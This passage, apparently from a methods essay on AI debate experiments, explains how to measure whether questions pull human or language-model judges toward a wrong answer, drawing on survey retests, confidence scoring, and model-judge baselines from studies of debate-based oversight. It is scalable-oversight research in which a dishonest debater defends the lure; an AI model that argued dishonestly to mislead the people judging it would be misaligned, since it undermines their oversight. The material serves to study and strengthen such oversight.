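The model has two parts. One estimates each student's ability and general level of confidence from all the answers and ratings. The other looks for hidden groups of students whose patterns differ after allowing for both. Each student receives a probability of belonging to each group, so the method doesn't need a cutoff for how confident a student must be to count as "sure".

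Chen and colleagues fitted the model to the answers of 773 seventh graders on an algebra test that included some material their classes had not yet covered. They found two groups, one that was confident on the new material and one that was not, although the second had higher general self-confidence. A cut-off on students' average ratings could therefore have labelled the wrong group overconfident on the new material. Group membership was significantly associated with whether students had looked at the material in advance.

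Like Bock's model, though, this model is designed to describe people. Confidence on untaught material isn't necessarily misplaced, since a student who has read ahead may know the answer. With a small survey, a simpler correction is to subtract each person's average certainty across all questions from their certainty rating on each one. A question that makes cautious people unusually sure of a wrong answer would then stand out.

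### Asking the same people twice

These methods all count a person as certain if they say they are. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, tested this assumption by asking people the same questions twice, because somebody who firmly believes a falsehood should still believe it a few weeks later.

Graham ran five surveys, on foreign aid, political controversies, science and COVID-19. The two science surveys put two-option questions to 2,999 people, who rated their certainty from 50% to 100% and answered again within about seven weeks. Graham scored each person by the probability they gave their original answer when asked again. Someone who repeated that answer with 90% certainty scored 0.90, and someone who switched and was 70% sure of the new answer scored 0.30.

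On questions about disputed science, people who had been 100% certain of a wrong answer gave it an average probability of 0.77 the second time. People who had been 100% certain of the right answer to the same questions gave it an average of 0.93. A rating of 100% can only stay the same or fall, so any noise in the scale will lower the average. But noise alone should have lowered the ratings for right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

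The same weakness appeared on uncontroversial questions. People who had been completely certain that electrons are larger than atoms gave that answer an average probability of 0.72 on the second survey. For the claim that lasers work by focusing sound waves, the average was 0.79. People who had been less sure of their wrong answers gave them probabilities closer to 0.5. Those who had been 80% to 89% certain about electrons, for example, gave their first answer only 0.55.

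To rule out the possibility that people had learned the truth between surveys, Graham also measured belief twice within a single session. After stating how certain they were, respondents chose between winning a prize if their answer was right and a fixed chance of winning the same prize, such as 8 in 10. Among those who had claimed complete certainty about a wrong answer to a political knowledge question, these choices implied a probability of about 0.81 that the answer was right, rather than 1.

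Graham concludes that most of these answers are "miseducated" guesses. People search their memory for anything relevant, find something that favours one answer, and feel sure for the moment, but on another day they may remember something else. For example, many who were certain that Republicans controlled the House of Representatives may have been thinking of the Senate and the presidency, which Republicans did control at the time.

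The size of the effect varied a lot between questions. The table uses the counts in Graham's *Abridged appendix to Measuring Misperceptions?* to compare how common nine wrong answers were with how well people's certainty in them lasted. The second column is the share of people who gave the wrong answer in the first survey.

| Wrong answer | Share who gave it | Number 100% certain | Average probability when asked again |
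|---|---|---|---|
| World temperatures have not risen | 9% | 34 | 0.54 |
| The continents do not move | 13% | 32 | 0.58 |
| Evidence shows vaccines cause autism | 16% | 46 | 0.78 |
| The Sun goes around the Earth | 17% | 44 | 0.59 |
| Evidence shows GM foods are unsafe | 27% | 64 | 0.79 |
| Electrons are larger than atoms | 30% | 96 | 0.72 |
| COVID-19 deaths were below the official toll | 31% | 98 | 0.74 |
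| Lasers focus sound waves | 43% | 61 | 0.79 |
| Trump secured cuts to the CDC's budget before the pandemic | 62% | 118 | 0.86 |

Certainty tended to last better on questions that more people got wrong (rank correlation 0.77). One possible reason is that a few people in any survey click the wrong option or don't read the question. When hardly anyone believes the falsehood, these careless answers make up a large part of the wrong ones, and people are unlikely to repeat them. In one of the science surveys, people who were certain of a wrong answer to a disputed question averaged 0.81 on the retest if they had passed both attention checks, and 0.58 if they had failed at least one.

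The results from these nine questions suggest that Graham's averages may understate how well confidence lasts on a counterintuitive question, where the wrong answer is popular by design. They can't settle the matter, because few people were certain of their answers on each question. Some instability also remains even on the budget question, where the 0.86 was below the 0.93 for people who were certain of right answers to disputed questions.

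### Stable questions and changeable people

A question can mislead the same share of people in every survey even if some of the people it misleads change. Suppose 100 people each have a 70% chance of choosing a tempting wrong answer whenever they see a question. About 70 will choose it in the first survey and about 70 in the second. But only about 58 will give the same answer twice, 49 of them wrong both times and 9 right both times. The question strongly tempts people toward the wrong answer even though none of them has a fixed belief about it.

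Graham's foreign aid survey asked which of four programmes received the least federal money, and 28% correctly chose foreign aid. One to three weeks later, 29% answered correctly, so the question was almost exactly as difficult as before, even though only 49% of those who had been wrong chose the same option again. To show that the pull of a tempting wrong answer is also stable, an experimenter would need to compare the share of people who chose that answer each time.

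Physics tests show a similar contrast between reliable overall results and changing individual answers. Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011), in *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, gave the inventory twice in one week to 100 students, with no mechanics review in between. The test's internal consistency was high, but 31% of the individual responses changed. In a 2008 master's thesis, Glen Davenport repeated another mechanics test after four weeks. The group results were very reliable, but introductory students gave the same answer to only about 60% of the questions. These results concern whole tests more than single questions, so they don't show that the same wrong answer remained tempting on each question.

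Graham's objection therefore matters little for a pull score. A judge reads a debate within minutes or hours of seeing the question, and a mistaken inference made on the spot can sway the verdict as a lasting belief would. If 70% of judges are likely to make that inference, the dishonest debater has an advantage whether or not they would make it again next month.

The objection does limit what an experimenter can claim about individual judges. Someone who confidently chose a lure in a survey last month may no longer favour it, so the experimenter has to ask again just before the debate. And a debate that corrects a passing inference may not correct a deeply held belief. Deeply held false beliefs seem obviously harder to correct, but Graham knew of no study that had confirmed this, perhaps because surveys had rarely managed to measure how deeply a belief is held.

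A repeat survey should report how stable both the overall results and individual people's answers are. For each question, the experimenter can compare the share of respondents choosing the lure, and the share choosing it confidently, across the two surveys. The experimenter can also report how many of the people who chose the lure the first time chose it again, and the same for the correct answer. If the shares are stable but individual answers are not, people probably choose the lure because of an inference that many are liable to make. If both are stable, more of the respondents may hold a lasting belief, although some could be remembering their earlier answers.

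### Designing the survey

The respondents should come from the same population as the judges. When the judge is a model, the experimenter has to survey the model. In Graham's survey of political controversies from June 2019 to June 2020, among people who had chosen a wrong answer, those whose party would benefit from it gave it an average probability of 0.60 the second time, and the others gave it 0.43. An average over both groups would be too low for the first and too high for the second. Repeat surveys also lose people. In the foreign aid survey, 1,749 of 2,916 respondents came back, and those who return may be more careful than those who don't.

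A "don't know" option filters out many blind guesses, as Graham notes, but people who still choose an answer may be unsure of it. People also differ in how willing they are to say "don't know", and earlier research that Graham cites found that women did so more often than men. Since a judge must eventually pick a side, it is better to make respondents choose an answer and then let them say it was a guess. Graham's earlier work found that adding a certainty scale did not change people's answers on average.

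The bottom of the confidence scale should match the chance of guessing correctly, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A short exercise can help people use the scale consistently. Graham had half of the respondents in the science surveys read about four imaginary people answering a question on petrol prices. One of them, a city dweller without a car, had no idea of the answer and so should have been 50% sure. The exercise took most people under 80 seconds and raised the correlation between the two surveys' measures of false belief from 0.15 to 0.21, which is still low.

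A question's wording or illustration can also lead people to a wrong answer. One of Potgieter and colleagues' questions showed a man and a boy pulling a crate with ropes drawn at equal lengths, and over a third of the students took the picture for a scale diagram of the forces. Another question, about marks on a paper tape, had two defensible answers. The students' written explanations revealed both flaws, so asking a few dozen people to explain their answers before the full survey can help catch such problems.

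The number of respondents needed depends on what the experimenter wants to estimate. With 100 people per question, a 40% share of confident lure choices has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a strong lure from a weak one. Measuring how often people repeat those choices takes many more respondents. If 60% of respondents return, as in the foreign aid survey, only about 24 of the 40 who confidently chose the lure will answer again, and the share who repeat their choice will have a margin of error of about 20 points. Halving that margin requires starting with about 400 people per question.

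Even 400 respondents may be too few when the wrong answer is less tempting. Only 3.5% of Graham's respondents were completely certain that electrons are larger than atoms, so a survey of 400 would include about 14 such people before anyone dropped out.

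## Weighting errors by confidence

The share of respondents who choose a lure and are sure of it depends on how much confidence counts as "sure". On a question with two answers, an experimenter can avoid setting a cut-off by weighting each wrong answer in proportion to the respondent's confidence in it.

Each respondent picks an answer and states a confidence *c*, from 0.5 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. A wrong answer scores 2*c* − 1, which ranges from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for an answer given with certainty. A right answer scores 0. The *confidence-weighted error* is the average score over all respondents.

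That average doesn't reflect how sure the people with the right answer were. Subtracting the same quantity calculated for right answers gives a *signed score*, which runs from −1 (everyone certain and right) to 1 (everyone certain and wrong). This score equals 1 minus twice the average probability that respondents give to the correct answer.

### Two questions that 40% answer correctly

In an invented example, 40% of people answer each of two questions correctly. On the first, which has a tempting wrong answer, people who answer wrongly have a confidence of 0.9 and people who answer correctly have a confidence of 0.7. On the second, which is baffling, everyone has a confidence of 0.55.

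On the tempting question, wrong answers contribute 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and right answers 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the signed score is 0.32. On the baffling question, wrong answers contribute 0.06 and right answers 0.04, so the signed score is 0.02. An accuracy of 40% is below chance, so unless the shortfall is luck, the baffling question misleads some people too, though they don't believe the wrong answer very strongly.

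The confidence-weighted error and the matching figure for right answers are worth reporting alongside their difference, the signed score. With only two options, counts of answers gave *K* − *M*, the share of judges who know minus the share who are misled, but neither share separately. If everyone who knows or is misled reported a confidence of 1, and every guesser 0.5, the confidence-weighted error would equal *M* and the matching figure for right answers would equal *K*. Confidence ratings could then separate the two shares, as a third option would have. The signed score would give only *M* − *K*, which can already be calculated from accuracy. For example, if half the judges are certain of each answer, the signed score is 0, just as it is when everybody guesses, but the confidence-weighted error is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

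### Brier and logarithmic scores

Forecasters have standard ways to penalise misplaced confidence. The Brier score is the average of (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability a respondent gives to the correct answer. (Some versions add the squared error on the other answer, which doubles every score.) The logarithmic score is the average of log₂(1/*p*). It uses the same formula as surprisal, but with each person's stated probability in place of the share of people who answered correctly.

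| | Tempting question | Baffling question | Everyone says 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted error | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Signed score | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.522 | 0.2625 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score (bits) | 2.20 | 1.04 | 1 |

The last column shows the Brier score people would get by reporting that they have no idea. Respondents did barely worse than that on the baffling question. Their score was more than twice as bad on the tempting question, where they would have done much better to say they had no idea.

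Both scores reward honesty, which matters if the experimenter pays respondents for good ratings. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer gets the lowest expected Brier penalty, 0.24, by saying 0.6. If the signed score were the penalty, the same person would do best by claiming to be certain. An experimenter can pay people by the Brier score and still use the signed score to describe the question.

The Brier score is less suitable as a measure of pull, because it is equal to

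0.25 + (signed score)/2 + [average of (2*c* − 1)²]/4

The last term grows with confidence, whether the answer is right or wrong. If half of the respondents are right and half are wrong, all with a confidence of 0.8, the Brier score is 0.34. That is worse than the 0.25 they would get by giving each answer a probability of 0.5, even though both answers attracted equal numbers of people and equal confidence.

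The logarithmic score has a different weakness, which is that it becomes infinite if even one person is completely certain of a wrong answer. Many people do claim complete certainty in surveys, although Graham found that it often fades within weeks. Capping confidence at 0.99 limits the penalty to 6.6 bits, but the average then depends heavily on the cap chosen.

### Confidence follows the popular answer

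People are usually more confident when they are right, which suggests that they can tell good answers from bad ones. A 1975 experiment by Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, made this ability seem surprisingly strong. Participants matched pairs of foreign words with pairs of English opposites, including words from languages they had never heard of. They got 58% right, and their accuracy rose from 54% on matches they called wild guesses to 66% on those they felt surest about.

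In a follow-up, Koriat added words whose sound suggested the wrong meaning to most people. On those words, participants were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Their confidence had tracked how appealing a match was to people in general, and for most of the original words the appealing match happened to be correct. Koriat calls this the consensuality principle.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, tested the principle by asking 41 psychology students 105 two-option general-knowledge questions, many of them misleading. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat sorted the questions into three groups: those where a clear majority (at least 28 students) chose the right answer, those where a clear majority chose the wrong answer, and those with no clear majority. The last two columns of the table are approximate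 because they were calculated by applying the formulas above to Koriat's averages.

| Questions | Correct | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Confidence-weighted error | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right (35) | 81% | 80% | 67% | 0.06 | −0.42 |
| No clear majority (57) | 53% | 65% | 64% | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Majority wrong (13) | 23% | 66% | 70% | 0.31 | 0.24 |

(Koriat's text gives the accuracy for the top row as 77.8% and the confidence as 80.6%, but also calls the students underconfident on these questions, so the two numbers are almost certainly swapped.)

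On the questions that most students missed, 29 of 39 students were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The pattern was the same in the more and less knowledgeable halves of the group. Right answers came faster than wrong ones on the questions most students got right, but slower on the questions most got wrong. On both kinds of question, students were more confident in answers they reached quickly. Judging an answer by how quickly it comes works well unless the question has a lure.

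*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) collected 16 experiments with enough misleading items to check the pattern. The tasks included judging which of two lines was longer, recognising sentences from a list, predicting other people's preferences and deciding whether Toronto or Venice is further north. In all 16, people were more confident when right than when wrong on the ordinary items, and the reverse was true on the misleading ones.

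One explanation is that people judge an answer by how consistently their thoughts support it. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that a person samples considerations from a pool that most people share, and feels more confident the more those considerations agree. Suppose 70% of the considerations in the pool favour the lure and the rest favour the correct answer, and each person thinks of three and goes with the majority. About 78% of people will choose the lure, and for 44% of them all three considerations will favour it. Of the people who choose the correct answer, only about one in eight will have thought of three considerations that all favour it.

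If this is right, confidence is not independent evidence of a pull, because the consensuality principle already predicts high confidence in a lure that most people chose. But the principle doesn't fully explain confidence. When Koriat matched the two kinds of question on the size of the majority, the popular answer led by 15.8 points in confidence when it was right but by only 4.8 when it was wrong. Presumably some students knew the correct answers to the misleading questions and were sure of them, which narrowed the gap.

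A gap of about 5 points is also far smaller than the 20 points in the invented tempting question. To see how much it matters, let *a* be the share who answer correctly, *m* the average confidence over everyone, and *g* the confidence of wrong answers minus that of right answers. Then

signed score = (2*m* − 1)(1 − 2*a*) + 4*a*(1 − *a*)*g*

The first term depends on how many people were wrong and how confident people were overall. Only the second depends on whether people were more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. The terms are 0.13 and 0.19 for the invented question, and 0.21 and 0.03 for Koriat's misleading questions. In real data, a high signed score may therefore add little information beyond accuracy.

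The principle also makes it risky to combine judges' votes by confidence. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, paired people's answers after the fact and took the more confident answer from each pair. This beat the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but reduced accuracy on questions that most got wrong. A panel of debate judges that deferred to its most confident member could also become less accurate on a counterintuitive question.

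### The hard-easy effect

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. In two-option tests, people tend to be overconfident when they get fewer than about 75% of the questions right and underconfident when they get more right. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

The effect can raise confidence-weighted error enough to make a merely hard question look tempting. On Koriat's questions with no clear majority, students got 53% right, close to chance, yet reported an average confidence of 65%. Their confidence-weighted error was 0.13, even though neither answer had much of an advantage. The signed score stayed near zero because the extra confidence was spread over right and wrong answers alike. But the extra confidence only cancels out when accuracy is near 50%. At 40% correct, raising everyone's confidence from 0.55 to 0.75 raises the signed score from 0.02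 to 0.10.

Psychologists have proposed various biases to explain the effect, such as a tendency to search memory for reasons to support an answer already chosen. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argues that most of the effect can be explained without them. A confidence scale that starts at 50% lets a guesser's rating err upward but not downward, so careless ratings alone make people look overconfident on hard questions. Accuracy is also used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, so if a group does badly on a set of questions by chance, the set looks harder and the group looks more overconfident.

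In 17 sets of questions from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues found that overconfidence fell by 6.3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for both problems, the fall was 2.0 points, and the margin of error included zero.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, shows why the effect is so hard to avoid. Across a series of tests,

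cov(accuracy, overconfidence) = cov(accuracy, confidence) − var(accuracy)

and a hard-easy effect is present whenever this is negative. That is bound to happen if average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. In Merkle's model, people start with a correct sense of their chances on each question and then add some random error when they state it. If those chances are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, the effect is certain to appear as long as the variance of the error is below 0.167, and estimates from real experiments are between 0.015 and 0.03. People whose ratings are perfect on every question show the effect, and so do people whose ratings have nothing to do with the questions.

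So the hard-easy effect is weak evidence of a bias in how people think. An experimenter still has to deal with it, because a guesser who reports 0.65 confidence adds to the confidence-weighted error whether a bias or a careless click caused the rating. As when identifying a lure, the experimenter should choose questions using one group of respondents and score those questions using another.

Artefacts don't explain everything in the dispute. Juslin and colleagues also compared questions that researchers had chosen with questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all pairs of countries. Across 95 chosen samples and 35 random ones, average confidence was 73% on both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the chosen questions and 72% on the random ones. The chosen questions were harder, but overconfidence still differed when the researchers compared only samples with about 65% correct. It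 was 10 points on the chosen questions and 5 points on the random ones.

Their explanation is that question writers like surprising facts and so include too many cases where a normally reliable inference fails. Many of those questions would count as counterintuitive. On that reading, about half of the overconfidence on the chosen questions was associated with their difficulty and the other half with how researchers had picked them. Debate questions are also nearly always hand-picked.

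### A century of confidence-weighted tests

Teachers and psychologists began weighting answers by confidence in the early 20th century, according to *Considerations for Designing Measures of Confidence* by Koevoets-Beach, Kurdi and Balabanoff. Henmon, one of the first to do so, warned in 1911 that confidence and accuracy were generally correlated but that confidence was "not a reliable index of accuracy". In the 1930s, researchers reported that giving more weight to confident answers made test scores more reliable. In the 1960s, the statistician Bruno de Finetti and others treated confidence ratings as personal probabilities, which allowed tests to give credit for partial knowledge.

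The scores also measured personality. Work up to the early 1970s found that some people tend to be certain and others uncertain, to a degree that their knowledge doesn't fully explain. A cautious student could therefore score lower than a bold one who knew no more. Weighted scoring declined, and researchers used confidence ratings for other purposes, such as finding misconceptions with tools like the Certainty of Response Index.

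That objection is more serious for a test of people than for a test of questions. If the same 100 people answer every question in a debate survey, their boldness or caution affects all the scores in a broadly similar way. But if different people answer different questions, one question may look more tempting because bolder people happened to answer it.

Even a single group can be so confident that its ratings carry little information. Curtis, Lind and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying Student Misconceptions in Biomedical Course Assessments in Dental Education*, gave 20 clinical questions to 105 dental students, who rated each answer from 1 (very unsure) to 4 (very sure). The average rating was 3.6. Students were sure or very sure of 96% of their right answers, but also of 75% of their wrong ones. They were no less sure of wrong answers that could have harmed a patient than of harmless ones.

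Curtis and colleagues counted a misconception whenever a student was at least sure of a wrong answer that could lead to inappropriate or harmful treatment. Four questions, which asked students to interpret a radiograph or a clinical picture, produced 74% of the misconceptions. Students did poorly on these questions, and in a group where three out of four mistakes are confident, any question that many people miss will produce many confident errors. The four questions may also have been unusually tempting.

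### Correcting for confidence habits and difficulty

To correct for personal habits, the experimenter can subtract each respondent's average confidence from their ratings, as already suggested. Statisticians call this centring. Suppose Ana's average is 0.90 and Ben's is 0.60, and both get a question wrong, Ana at 0.90 confidence and Ben at 0.75. Ana contributes 0.8 to the confidence-weighted error and Ben only 0.5. After centring, Ana's rating is 0 and Ben's is +0.15, so the question drew unusual confidence from Ben but not from Ana. If people also differ in how much of the scale they use, the experimenter can divide each centred rating by the standard deviation of that person's ratings.

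Centred ratings are no longer probabilities, so they can't be used in the Brier or logarithmic formulas. The experimenter can instead compare the average centred rating of people who chose the wrong answer with that of people who chose the right one, or with that of people who chose wrong answers on other questions. Centring also needs a varied survey, because if most questions have strong lures, each respondent's average rating already includes the lures' effect, and subtracting it hides some of that effect. Nor can centring help with a respondent who answers 100% to everything.

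The raw score is the better guide to what judges believe before a debate. Even if Ana is 90% sure of most things, she still starts the debate 90% sure of the wrong answer, and the honest debater has to overcome that confidence. The centred score is the better guide to which questions are more tempting than others.

Centring doesn't correct for overconfidence on hard questions, since that affects everybody. Correcting for it requires control questions that the same people find hard but that have no lure. Koriat's questions with no clear majority are a rough example. Students who got them wrong were 64% confident, even though little drew them to the wrong answer. On the misleading questions they were 70% confident, about 6 points higher.

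The confidence-weighted errors differed by more, at 0.31 for the misleading questions and 0.13 for the controls. If students had been only 64% confident in their wrong answers to the misleading questions, as they were on the controls, the error would have been about 0.22. So roughly half of the difference arose because more students were wrong, and the rest because they were more confident in their wrong answers. A two-answer control without a lure can't match a misleading question on accuracy, because people who guess will still be right about half the time.

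## What a model judge answers before any debate

When the judge is a language model, the experimenter can put each question to that same model many times before the debate. If every attempt starts a new conversation, the model has no memory of its earlier answers, unlike people in a repeat survey. But twenty answers from one model still come from a single judge, so they measure how strongly a question inclines that model toward a wrong answer, not how many other models it would mislead.

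### Taking the baseline

A judge's *baseline answer* is the answer it gives when shown the question and the candidate answers but no arguments. The full measurement takes five steps.

1. Write down exactly what the judge is: the model and its version, its instructions, its sampling settings, and whether it uses extended reasoning, which means writing out its working before it answers. The instructions should be the ones for the debate, with the debate itself left out.
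2. Ask the question without candidate answers 20 times, in a new conversation each time. Count how often each answer comes up.
3. Show the question with its two candidate answers but no arguments, again 20 times. List the lure first in 10 of them and second in the other 10.
4. Record how confident the model is in each answer, either from the probabilities it gives the options or from a figure it states.
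5. Do all of this once with extended reasoning on and once with it off.

The experimenter should collect free answers first, because showing the model a list of candidates changes the task. A model that would have answered $20 to the price puzzle may notice the mistake once it can check $10 against the total. Another model might find $20 plausible as an option even though it would never have produced that answer itself. Free answers also show which wrong answer this model gives most often, and the dishonest debater should defend that one. As with people, the experimenter should pick the lure from half of the samples and measure how often it appears in the rest.

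Suppose the model chooses the false answer in 18 of the 20 samples with candidate answers. A model with no preference between the answers would choose the false one that often in only about one set of 20 samples in 5,000, so the question almost certainly draws the model toward the false answer, though the true rate at which the model chooses it could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A lower cut-off produces more false alarms. A model with no preference would choose the false answer at least 15 times in about one set in 50, so screening 500 questions at that cut-off could produce around 10 false alarms.

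If the model chooses the false answer only 10 times, it may favor neither answer, or it may tend to choose whichever option comes first. Splitting the samples by the order of the options shows which is happening.

| | False answer listed first | False answer listed second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pull | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 |
| Indifference | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 |
| Habit of choosing the first option | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 |

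The average of the two rates measures the pull, and half the difference between them measures the habit. In the top row, the pull is 0.9 and the habit is 0.1. If the experimenter had always listed the false answer first, the model in the bottom row would have chosen it 20 times out of 20, which would have looked like the strongest pull of all.

Counts also depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives the false answer a probability *p* chooses it with that probability. At another temperature *T*, a model choosing directly between two options picks the false one with probability

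*p*^(1/*T*) / [*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)]

With *p* = 0.6 and *T* = 0.2, this comes to 0.88, or about 18 samples in 20. A slight preference can therefore produce the same count as a strong one. The count still predicts how the judge will answer at that temperature, but it is a poor guide to how much evidence would change the answer. The experimenter needs the probabilities themselves to estimate that.

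### What the judge can do alone

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used a simpler baseline called *direct question-answering*, where the judge saw only the question and two answers. They ran debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each, and had that model and three weaker ones judge the debates. They then compared each judge's accuracy after a debate with its baseline accuracy.

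Without that comparison, 75% accuracy after a debate could mean that the judge had learned a great deal or that it already knew most of the answers. On three of the sets, the debaters also had an article that the judge couldn't see. For these sets, the researchers tested the judge alone without the article, to see how well it could do from general knowledge and guessing, and again with the article, to see how well it could do with full information.

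On the text-only sets with no article, debate beat consultancy but did not reliably beat the baseline of direct question-answering. Compared with that baseline, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and lowered the accuracy of both Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

A set's average accuracy can't show which questions pull the judge toward the wrong answer, though. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on 100 two-answer questions. It might have a 70% chance on every question, or it might always get the same 70 right and the other 30 wrong. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the dishonest debater starts well ahead on 30 questions. TruthfulQA, one of the nine sets, consists of questions chosen to draw wrong answers from models, so it may well contain questions like those 30.

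Kenton and colleagues also generally made two-answer questions by keeping the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random. If one of a question's three wrong options is a lure, this method leaves it out two times in three.

They randomised the order of the answers, which was reasonable for their purpose. Their judges often favoured one position, but showing every question in both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy. A habit of choosing the first option cancels out over hundreds of questions, but on a single question shown in one order, it looks the same as a pull towards that answer. The judges' preference for a position was also stronger in debates than in direct question-answering, so a judge that shows no such habit when answering directly might still show one after reading the arguments.

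The researchers also used their baseline to find out which answer the stronger model preferred. When a consultant argued for its own choice and that choice was wrong, judges did worse than when the experimenters had assigned the consultant a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. Those questions may also have wrong answers that attract both models. Comparing the consultant's and judge's baseline answers to each question would help to tell which explanation is right.

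### Reading a model's confidence

A model that answers without reasoning produces a probability for every symbol that could come next. If the options are labelled A and B, the probabilities of those two labels show its confidence in each answer. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, read these probabilities from two open models, kept only those for the valid labels, and rescaled them to add up to 1. For example, if a model gave 0.72 to A, 0.18 to B and 0.10 to other symbols, the rescaled probabilities would be 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. The rescaling changed little, because the valid labels already had a median of at least 0.997 of the total probability in both models.

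With option probabilities, an experimenter can distinguish a preference of 0.6 from one of 0.9 in a single call, whereas counting answers would take dozens. The experimenter can also average the probabilities over both orders and use them directly in the signed score. If the lure gets 0.95 when it is first and 0.65 when it is second, its average is 0.80 and the signed score is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

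Not every model gives access to these probabilities. Kenton and colleagues couldn't get them from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The probabilities are also less useful when the model uses extended reasoning, because it has usually settled on one option in its written reasoning before it answers. Two runs might end with probabilities of 0.99 for opposite answers, so the experimenter has to average over many runs.

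The remaining method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model that writes text, but *Our Own Jev* (2026) objects that the model writes the figure as text rather than computing it. An experimenter who has only stated confidence can at least compare it with the counts of each answer across repeated samples. If a model gives its confidence as 95% but changes its answer in half of the samples, the counts measure its belief better.

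Much of the recent evidence on option probabilities comes from Jev, a commercial system that TypeSafe AI announced on 15 September 2026, according to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026). A user gives Jev a description of a situation and a question with fixed options, and it returns only a probability for each option, with no written reasoning. It can also answer yes-or-no questions and place something on a scale. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking.

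TypeSafe describes Jev's probabilities as calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% should be right. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets and found that its probabilities for multiple-choice options were well calibrated, but its yes-or-no probabilities needed adjusting. In a test of detecting malicious instructions hidden in text, Jev ranked the examples almost perfectly, but gave only half of the malicious ones a probability above 50%. A baseline should therefore ask the judge to choose between two answers, rather than whether one of them is true. The result for Jev also doesn't carry over to other systems. *Jev-IDS* (2026) cites a study of police crash reports which found that researchers must check calibration separately for each model and task.

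Calibration is averaged over many questions, so a model can be well calibrated overall and still be confidently wrong on a group of counterintuitive ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 95% confidence, and gets 950 right. It is perfectly calibrated. But the set might include 40 questions with a strong lure, and the model might have gotten all of them wrong, which would account for 40 of its 50 errors.

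Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found signs of this when they used Jev to compare pairs of answers. Low confidence was generally a good guide to which verdicts to pass on to a slower reasoning model, but it was less reliable on "style-adversarial" pairs, where the style of the answers is meant to mislead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a randomly chosen wrong verdict had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one 87% of the time on normal pairs and 77% of the time on style-adversarial ones. On prose with no reference answer, the figure was 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

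Measuring pull doesn't require a judge's confidence to match the truth, because the aim is to find confidence in wrong answers. Poor calibration is a failure for someone who wants to know when to trust a judge, but here it causes trouble mainly when comparing models. If one model reports 95% confidence for nearly everything and another rarely goes above 70%, the same signed score doesn't reflect the same pull. Subtracting each model's average confidence, as with people, makes the comparison fairer.

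### Puzzles that catch people but not models

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases*, wrote 150 new questions modelled on the cognitive reflection test. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table takes their figures from a reprint in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The last column divides the number of intuitive wrong answers by the number of all answers that weren't correct.

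| | Correct | Intuitive wrong answer | Lure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 455 people | 38% | 55% | 0.89 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 0.84 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer even more often than people did. ChatGPT-3.5 still got 41% of the questions wrong, but most of its wrong answers were not the intuitive one. A survey of people would have correctly identified GPT-3's most common wrong answer, but would have greatly overstated how often both later models gave the intuitive answer.

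Yang and colleagues gave the same 150 questions to Jev. Fifty were modeled on the bat-and-ball problem, 50 on a puzzle about how long a number of machines take to make a number of widgets, and 50 on one about a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day. Each question had four options: the correct answer, the intuitive one and two other wrong answers. The researchers presented the options in four different orders and averaged the results.

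Jev chose the correct answer on 99% of the questions and the intuitive one on 1%. A system could do well without working out the answers, by avoiding any number that looked like the usual trap. So every question also had a *control version*, a near-copy in which the intuitive answer was right. In the bat-and-ball type, for example, the control stated the price of one item. Jev got 96% of the controls right, which rules out a simple habit of avoiding intuitive answers.

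In an early run, Jev got only 88% of the controls right, partly because some questions were ambiguous. One asked how long 7 people need to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours. The intended answer was 4 hours, but if each person makes a whole jacket, the answer is 7. The researchers added a sentence saying that people share the work evenly, and accuracy on controls of this type rose from 78% to 92%. Without this change, an experimenter might have blamed Jev's judgment for errors caused by unclear wording.

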